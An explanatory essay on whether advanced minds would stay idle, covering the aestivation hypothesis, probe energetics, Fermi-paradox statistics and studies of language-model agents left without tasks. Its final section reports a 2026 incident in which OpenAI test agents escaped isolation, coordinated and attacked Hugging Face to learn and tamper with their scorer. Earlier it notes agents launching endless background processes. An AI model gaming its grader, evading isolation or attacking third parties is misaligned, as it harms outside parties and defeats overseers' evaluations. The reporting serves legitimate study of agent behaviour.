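Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations have mostly "seen it all" in the present universe and so gain little more information by staying awake. This knowledge makes waiting less of a sacrifice, but the reason to wait is what the civilization plans to do afterwards. The argument is close to the claim that a mind that knew everything would have nothing to do, but differs in that these civilizations still want something. One that wanted nothing would have no reason to arrange to wake up.

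In the hypothesis, a civilization doesn't ignore distant events. It spreads across a large region to secure raw materials before it goes to sleep. Some civilizations might instead be content to wait in one solar system, since even one planet's materials will eventually let them do a great deal. Sandberg and colleagues think such civilizations might be common, but they wouldn't explain the empty sky, because their restraint wouldn't stop less patient civilizations from acting.

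### Why the energy might as well be used now

Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the theory of reversible computing, argues with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the aestivation hypothesis gets the physics wrong. They accept that erasing a bit pushes disorder, or entropy, out of the computer, but they deny that it has to go into the radiation that fills space.

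A civilization with a hot tank and a cold tank can run an engine on the heat that flows between them. The engine can power the eraser, which puts the disorder into the cold tank, until the two tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how much more disordered the tanks could become, a quantity physicists call negentropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whether the sky is at 3 K or at 10⁻³⁰ K. The present universe is full of hot stars and cold planets, so a civilization can use these differences to compute now without losing anything.

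Waiting does help once everything the civilization owns is at one temperature and the only difference left is between its store and the sky. If the store is at temperature R and the sky at T, the number of erasures is proportional to

R/T − 1 − ln(R/T)

With a store at 300 K and a sky at 3 K, this comes to 94. If the civilization waits until the sky has cooled to 0.03 K, the figure rises to 9,990, about 106 times as many. If it instead starts using the store straight away and keeps drawing on it as the sky slowly cools, it gets hardly more than 94.

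Even then, Bennett and colleagues point out, the civilization could enclose some of today's background radiation in an insulated box and use that as its cold tank. Because it keeps control of the box, it loses nothing. It could keep building boxes as long as it could reach more matter to make them from. Waiting would help only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up all the differences within that matter. In their view, the cooling of the sky is an extra incentive to seize as much of the universe as possible, even the parts that seem useless.

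If they are right, an intelligence that wanted to compute as much as possible would sleep only near the end of its existence, if at all. In a blog post, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Robin Hanson adds that computers waste less when they run slowly, so aliens might be slow, but they should still start as soon as possible. According to a note later added to *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the page for Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Sandberg, the new paper strongly disputed Sandberg's theory.

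Bennett and colleagues' reply also has limits. The original paper didn't model the argument for sleeping in enough detail, so they had to build their own model, which leaves out some features of an expanding universe. They say these features might undermine both sides' conclusions about the very distant future. That uncertainty gives little support to the claim that aliens should be asleep today, when there are so many temperature differences to exploit.

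### Letting the stars burn

Another objection is that stars would keep radiating energy into space while a civilization slept, and a civilization that meant to use that energy later should want to stop them. A participant in an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* argued that the energy lost is small compared with a gain of 10³⁰ but still astronomical, and should lead to engineering that we could see.

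Sandberg and colleagues had considered this. A star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light during its life, so a civilization that could turn matter directly into energy could still use nearly all of that mass. They say that if starlight had been a major loss, sleepers would have had good reason to put stars out or collect their light, and astronomers would have noticed.

That answer works for a civilization that ignores small percentages. By their estimates, a region 100 megaparsecs across, about the size of a supercluster of galaxies, contains about 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ kg of stars, and 0.07% of that is as much matter as almost a trillion Suns. Collecting some of the light need not take much energy. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity for building material would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. Storing the collected energy for a trillion years might be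 much harder, which is the best reason for a sleeper to leave the stars alone.

One of the paper's three authors conceded part of the objection in a post, *Hidden universal expansion*, writing that even sleeping civilizations should have automatic processes that gather gas from between the galaxies and keep stars from drifting away. The paper estimates that a civilization could in principle bring home thousands of times as much matter as its own supercluster contains before the expansion of space carried it out of reach. Gathering matter this way would be very conspicuous, and nobody has seen it. The authors conclude that any sleepers near us either have only local ambitions or don't mind if their territory breaks up into regions that can never communicate.

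### Guarding the territory

A sleeping civilization would have to stop others from using its supplies. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave automatic systems to guard them, which might, for example, forbid young civilizations to launch self-copying probes. Adding backup copies, even slowly, could give such a system some chance of lasting indefinitely. Wiblin and Harris warn in their introduction to the interview that we might not notice these systems until we broke their rules, and that doing so "might be our last action as a species".

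A sleeper might look idle for billions of years and then destroy a civilization within a few days. It responds to very few distant events, but those could include our building a superintelligence.

The participant who raised the objection about stars also questioned why the sleeper would mind somebody else using the light of whole galaxies if that light is too little to bother saving. A defender could answer that an impatient neighbour might also use up the matter, or become too strong to remove.

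Others in the same discussion wondered why guards would have let us get this far, when they could have diverted a small meteor towards the Earth centuries ago. One reply was that if they had, nobody would be here to ask, so our existence can't show that such guards are rare, only that any nearby ones haven't acted yet. Another participant imagined a more generous first arrival that gained very little from each extra galaxy. It might leave a trillionth of its territory to latecomers, let them flourish there and stop any probes they sent further.

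### What it takes to send a probe

The claim that distant action is too much trouble depends on how much energy it takes. A moving object has kinetic energy of ½mv². Ivliev considers a 10 kg probe at 1% of the speed of light, or 3 × 10⁶ metres per second, so the energy is

½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

A square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels near the Earth would take about nine hours to collect the energy needed to launch one probe. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so one second of its output would be enough for more than eight trillion probes, at least 20 for every star in the galaxy. This calculation leaves out braking at the destination and losses in the launcher. Even if these multiplied the energy needed by a thousand, the Sun would take less than a minute to produce enough to send one probe to every star.

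It is much harder to make a 10 kg machine that still works after a journey of thousands or millions of years and can then build things from local rock, and nobody has done it. Ivliev roughly guesses that in 50 to 200 years humanity will be able to run industry in space without people and launch interstellar probes.

In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg studied travel between galaxies and found, according to their later paper with Ćirković, that a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send colonizing machines to practically every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. Each new settlement would take only a small, brief investment, and a civilization that started earlier would reach more solar systems before its rivals.

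A civilization that starts earlier can also reach more galaxies, because the expansion of space is carrying distant ones away from us faster and faster. The table uses Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of the mass reachable at different speeds, which include gas and dark matter that may turn out to be useless.

| Plan | Mass within reach | Compared with one supercluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one supercluster | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kg | 1 |
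| Expand at 50% of light speed | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ kg | 1,900 |
| Expand at 80% of light speed | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ kg | 13,000 |
| Expand at 99% of light speed | 2.3 × 10⁵² kg | 69,000 |

The value of the extra matter depends on the civilization's goals. If it values happy or beautiful things wherever they are, distant galaxies are as good as near ones, but if it values knowledge that its whole population shares, galaxies that drift permanently out of contact are worth much less. A mind that wanted to gather all its knowledge in one place might therefore have a good reason not to go very far, though it would still have an entire supercluster to work on.

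### Quiet expansion

The Russian astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations would let AI make their big decisions, and that a rational AI might see no point in spreading across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev, an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, wrote his preprint partly in response. He agrees that an AI might reject empires and heroic voyages, but says that what is rational depends on its goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to make backups in other solar systems.

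He calls this quiet expansion. Small probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic information, lie dormant for long periods and copy themselves only within limits. There are about 10,000 stars within 100 light-years of us, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. If each probe made two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years, without anyone enclosing a star.

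Ivliev's condition for sending backups is

pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilization with no backups, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the programme. He compares the probes with a civilization that uses 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts. At the lower figure, one 10 kg probe a year takes about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. If the civilization valued its survival at only a single year's energy, a yearly risk of disaster of one in a billion would be enough to justify the launches, provided the backups worked.

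The formula leaves out any danger from the backups themselves. A probe that can repair and copy itself might turn into a rival after a few million years, when its makers could no longer correct it. If the programme creates a chance r of a disaster like that, the condition becomes

pV > c + rV

Because c is so small, the decision then depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than r. A cautious AI might stay at home because it didn't trust its own descendants, even if the probes took hardly any energy. Ivliev answers a similar worry, raised by Carl Sagan and William Newman in 1983, by proposing local checks and limits on copying. These would reduce r, but nobody knows by how much. A machine that stayed at home out of this distrust would also have a strong reason to stop anyone else's probes.

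Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* reported the proposal mainly as a reason why successful civilizations would be hard to see. But the preprint's main conclusion is that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever became capable of this kind of expansion, since otherwise we would expect to find its probes. This inference is weak so far, because a dormant 10 kg object could lie unnoticed on the Moon or an asteroid for a very long time, and Ivliev himself says that searches for such objects remain underdeveloped.

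### One exception is enough

If there are many advanced minds, it would take more than most of them staying at home to explain an empty sky. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a million alien civilizations, perhaps more different from one another than kangaroos are from squid. Maybe most of them hide or spend all their time playing video games, like the machine in Boyden's essay, but if just one had spread across a billion light-years and remade everything to its liking, we would have noticed. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* about civilizations that destroy themselves. If only 99% of them did so, the paradox would be almost as strong.

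If each civilization independently has a 99% chance of staying quiet, the chance that they all do falls quickly as their number grows.

| Number of civilizations | Chance that all stay quiet |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |

For a million civilizations to have an even chance of all staying quiet, each must have less than a one in 1.4 million chance of expanding. The same reasoning applies to groups within a civilization, if any of them can launch a probe without permission.

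The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that civilizations behave independently. If some law of nature made every sufficiently intelligent mind lose interest in the outside world, a million civilizations would all stay quiet for the same reason. A mere tendency to stay at home would not be enough to keep them all quiet. Smart claims there is such a law by using the word "invariably", and the strongest version of the argument that a superintelligence would do nothing includes the same claim.

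Force could also make civilizations behave alike. Sandberg and colleagues admit that civilizations are unlikely to agree closely enough on their own, since a single exception would undermine the explanation. They suggest that an old civilization might impose restraint on everyone in its territory. The sky would then look quiet because one superintelligence was actively policing all the others.

A civilization that did try to settle the galaxy might also fail. Ivliev describes a model by Geoffrey Landis in which colonies can travel only a limited distance and some choose not to send out any more, which leaves large unsettled gaps, and we could be in one of them. This explanation works only if the limits on travel last for billions of years and every later wave of settlers also skips our solar system.

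### Why active aliens might be invisible

An empty sky doesn't show that expanding civilizations are rare in the universe. In 2021 Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model of "loud" aliens, which expand and change everything they reach, and "quiet" ones, which don't. In Aaronson's account, a civilization that survives for about ten million years either becomes fairly quiet or spreads as a sphere at close to the speed of light. Light from such a sphere reaches an observer only slightly before the sphere does.

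After a time t, the first light has filled a sphere of radius ct, and a civilization expanding at speed v has filled one of radius vt. If we ignore the expansion of space, the proportion of the lit volume that it hasn't yet reached is

1 − (v/c)³

If a civilization expands at 90% of the speed of light, it has not yet reached 27% of the volume from which it can be seen. At 99%, that share is only 3%. So even if many superintelligences are remaking the universe, an untouched civilization could see them from only a few places. Anyone further away would see no sign of them, because the light would not have arrived yet.

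Hanson's model also offers an explanation for why humanity arrived so early. Small stars will shine for trillions of years, yet we appeared when the universe was only 13.8 billion years old. If expanding civilizations will eventually take over most of the available places, civilizations like ours can arise only before that happens. Hanson and his colleagues also conclude, in the title of their paper, that if loud aliens explain human earliness, "quiet aliens are also rare".

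An expanding civilization might hide on purpose. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that it could delay its most visible engineering until it had surrounded everyone nearby, so that nobody had enough warning to flee. Several readers found this unconvincing, one of them because the invaders could send fast, self-replicating machines and give no warning anyway. Still, it is another way a superintelligence could be active without our seeing any sign of it in the sky.

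A civilization travelling at close to the speed of light could cross our galaxy in about 100,000 years, so unless one set out very recently, it would have arrived by now. This makes recent origin a poor explanation for why we see no other civilizations in our own galaxy. Either no such civilization has arisen in the galaxy, or something has held it back, or it has come here and left us alone.

### What an empty sky can show about motives

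Astronomers have searched other galaxies for the heat of loud civilizations. Any machine that runs on starlight must give off the energy it uses, mostly as infrared light, so a galaxy full of star-sized computers would be dim in visible light and bright in infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) explains the reasoning behind one such search and argues that a spacefaring species should fill its galaxy quickly compared with the age of the universe. According to Ivliev, the search found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such a civilization.

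This is fairly good evidence that superintelligences were not using most of the starlight in the galaxies the astronomers examined, at the time the light left them. It is only weak evidence against a civilization that uses a few stars, and no evidence against a dormant one.

There may also be no other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating very uncertain quantities as if they were known. Suppose the galaxy has 300 billion stars, and the chance that a given star produces a civilization is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10²⁰. The average of the two predictions is about 150,000 civilizations, so silence seems astonishing. But there is still about a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty apart from us. When they account for the real uncertainties, they find a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable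 universe.

The silence is therefore some evidence that advanced minds become idle, but it is equally strong evidence that there are no other civilizations. Suppose someone starts with the credences in the first column below. An empty sky is certain if there are no other civilizations or all of them are idle, and has a 1% chance if many exist and some expand.

| Possibility | Credence before looking | Chance of an empty sky | Credence after looking |
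|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilizations nearby | 40% | 100% | 79% |
| Many, all idle | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Many, some expanding visibly | 50% | 1% | 1% |

Her credence in universal idleness has doubled, but it is still a quarter of her credence that nobody is out there. More years of silence would not change that ratio, but finding an old alien probe on the Moon would, because it would show that somebody had existed and had thought it worthwhile to send something here.

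## Language-model agents left without a task

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but researchers can leave today's language models without a task and record what they do. Companies now run many of these models as agents, much as Gwern predicted. Without a task, some agents start projects, some write about their own nature, and others reread the same files until the run ends. What they do depends partly on the program that runs the model.

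### The loop that keeps an agent going

A language model on its own does nothing between requests, however much it knows. It receives some text, calculates a continuation and stops, and it would stay stopped forever if nobody sent more text. It can't get bored then, because it isn't calculating anything.

A developer makes an agent by putting a language model inside a loop, like the short program that could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes an agent as a model that keeps running tools until it meets a stop condition. The loop typically ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches a length limit.

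The model controls only its reply. If the developer gives the agent no way to signal that it has finished, it has to keep replying even when it has nothing to do. If the limit is 50 turns, it can't act after the 50th.

A model can also write a loop for itself. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the computer ran each of the model's replies as a program that could call the model again. The models mostly wrote programs that recreated the ordinary loop, with one call to themselves per turn. Such an agent has more control over when it stops, but somebody still has to start it.

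Agents can also fail to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with access to email, a chat service and files. When given short, harmless tasks, the agents readily started background processes with no end condition.

### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from four companies, running each model three times for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each. He told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could save notes in a memory that lasted between cycles and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. As soon as an agent finished one cycle, the program started the next and gave the agent its earlier messages and thoughts.

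All 18 agents found something to do. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 chose to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and the agent designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad ones. It wrote a program to test the idea. It had no tool for running code, so it traced the program step by step in text and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it began by reading its own notes instead.

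The study's design made idleness unlikely. In the instructions, Szeider described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. The agents could not end a run. If one had replied that nothing was worth doing, the program would have started another cycle.

In the strict sense, though, all of the agents were close to idle, because they could affect the outside world only by sending messages to the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run. o3 sent an average of 0.7 but carried out a project every time, so an agent can evidently do a lot of work in its own notes with little effect on anything else.

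Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have strong training biases towards completing tasks and producing finished work. He thinks training on human writing, rather than self-awareness, most plausibly explains the patterns. That writing includes many stories about machines with nothing they have to do, some restless and some as withdrawn as Lem's GOLEM. A model given the role of a free agent may be continuing a familiar kind of story, so its choice is weak evidence about what a mind would do after working out the universe for itself.

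None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring about instrumental convergence in models of that period. But ten cycles is a short time, and an agent without a long-term goal has little reason to protect its future.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, or testing report, for its new model Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had connected two copies of the model and given them an open-ended prompt, such as one telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

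Anthropic counted the words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift into. It said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

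This is the closest any present-day system has come to resembling the contemplative superintelligence Harris imagined. But when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually said goodbye before reaching the spiritual themes or the silence. So the model seems to produce the silence when a conversation would otherwise have ended but the program keeps prompting it for another reply.

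*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a slight bias in the model grows when two copies talk, because each builds on what the other has written. If spiritual language made up 1% of the first message and each reply contained 15% more of it than the last, it would make up about two-thirds of the thirtieth reply. A bias too small to notice in one answer could therefore dominate a long conversation, even if neither copy had bliss as a goal.

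The drift also occurred when the model had something to do. In automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, including harmful ones, it entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

Anthropic also measured more directly how Claude Opus 4 ranked doing nothing. Its researchers repeatedly offered the model two tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some of the options were opt-outs such as "Do nothing". Only 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact ranked below these opt-outs, compared with 87.2% of the harmful tasks. The test was artificial, but it showed no general preference for inactivity.

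### Newer models and other endings

Anthropic repeated the conversations with newer models, 200 for each, and published the results in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. From the 4.5 generation onward, other endings replaced the blissful one.

| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanging single emoji | 66% |
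| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanging single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

If greater intelligence naturally led to serenity, the blissful ending should have become more common as the models improved. Instead, it disappeared. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because training may have changed in many other ways.

In one of the Mythos Preview conversations, the copies wrote a sonnet together and said goodbye. The program's loop then prompted them for more replies, so they exchanged emoji and further goodbyes, each promising to let the other have the last word. Anthropic found a "lack of directedness" in all the models when they had no external objective. Some pairs first invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

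The length of a test can also change the result. When users repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", it remarked on the repetition for about seven turns. It then began producing stories, fun facts or newsletters, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". An observer who stopped at turn 50 would have judged the model far more inventive than one who saw only the end.

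Conversations between models from other companies tend to end differently. A 2026 post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, each started with one of five slightly different invitations to talk about anything. Copies of GPT-5.2 wrote rules and procedures and then kept refining them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye, exchanged several blank messages, and then remarked that the silence had become another loop.

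Changing the prompt had mixed effects. The experimenter forbade GPT-5.2 to design systems or frameworks and asked for a natural conversation, but by turn 22 it was building a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter kept the ban and also told the copies to talk about climbing, they stayed on climbing in all three runs, though in relentless technical detail. So it is hard to know in advance whether a small change of wording will make little difference or change the whole conversation.

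The same post compares versions of OLMo, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Early in reinforcement learning, its conversations covered physics and gene editing. At a later point, four out of five consisted of calm remarks about listening and waiting. The later version probably knew very little more about the world than the earlier one, so what the training rewarded is a better explanation for the change than added knowledge. There were only five conversations at each point, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

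One reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suspected that the Claude Opus 4.5 runs had used a different prompt from the one the post described, because the copies seemed to know immediately that they were both AIs. Another pointed out that how a conversation ends may not show what a model prefers, just as a person may eat every crisp in the bowl despite being full. If that is right, a model may end in silence without preferring it.

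### Reading the files and doing nothing

A model in a conversation can do little except talk. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of realistic records that agents could work on, about a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained problems that needed attention, such as gaps in the data or reviews awaiting a decision. The agents could read and write files, run code, or end the run by calling an action named "finish".

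Ten models, mostly small or fairly old, carried out 1,800 runs without a task, each up to 50 turns long. Their instructions were "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task" or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. They opened the records in 96.9% of runs, but most did nothing further.

| Result of a run without a task | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing and continued to the limit | 80.3% |
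| Read at least five records, wrote nothing and finished | 2.7% |
| Wrote only empty or generic text | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

Someone who thinks a superintelligence would do nothing could cite this result as strong evidence. The agents' world was only a folder, and they examined it and left it alone. In 72% of runs by nine of the models, the agent named at least one of the problems, but it worked on one in only 4.3%.

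But their knowledge doesn't seem to have kept them inactive. Kozachek and Srivastava also asked the same models to write a short summary of the files. With this task, the agents opened the records less often, in only 50.0% of runs, but produced something in 86.0%. Agents without a task produced something in 16.0% of runs when the folder was empty and there was almost nothing to learn, compared with 18.7% when they had the records. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

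Many agents seem to have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to record its waiting as inaction. In only 0.8% of those runs, the agent wrote that the files should stay as they were, which might suggest contentment. This pattern fits with the models' training, in which developers reward them mainly for doing what people ask.

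Most agents didn't choose to rest, either. They could have called "finish" at any time, but in four-fifths of the runs they continued to the limit without writing anything. On average, they spent about 18 turns per run rereading files. They behaved like the knowledge-seeking agent that wandered around its maze once it had nothing left to learn.

Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both this study and Szeider's. In one run with the folders, it read every file once and finished on the ninth turn. In Szeider's study, where it had no way to finish, it continued for all ten cycles in each of three runs. The two studies used different tools and instructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same model can appear more or less inclined to keep working depending on whether its program lets it stop.

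The 80.3% figure may already be out of date. Kozachek and Srivastava later asked agents to "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing". Nine of the original models behaved much as they had before. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test, was much more active. It worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote something that contradicted the records.

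Rates for individual models changed with the wording of the prompt and between sets of runs, so a single percentage shouldn't carry much weight. The folders also never changed unless the agent changed them, so an agent that responds well to events would have looked inactive. A model that misreads a budget is very far from knowing almost everything, so none of these results can show what a machine would do once it had almost nothing left to learn.

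### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security challenges when many of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

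The agents had a task, but it was impossible for many of them. They began looking for ways to pass without solving it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents, rather than by stealing answers.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them and reject any they had not earned. They wanted to know how the check worked so that they could get past it. Unlike a pure knowledge-seeker, they wanted information because it might change what they did next. Not knowing how the check worked led them to act on a company that had nothing to do with their assigned challenges.

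METR understands that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would do nothing can fairly say that knowing this would have removed the agents' reason for the attack. But the agents would then have cheated successfully, and what they did afterwards would have depended on their next instruction and on whether the program kept running them.

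The evidence about the agents' motives is limited because METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI tools, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully explain why it acted. Still, the conclusion about the scorer fits the projects the agents organized among themselves, which were mostly attempts to trick or tamper with the grading.

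The agents' activity wound down after many of their runs terminated on 12 July, and not because the agents had learned enough. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together.

It also isn't clear why the agents were so persistent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of misbehaviour. If they did, the agents kept going partly because training had rewarded earlier versions for doing so, and the same training could make a much better-informed successor just as persistent.
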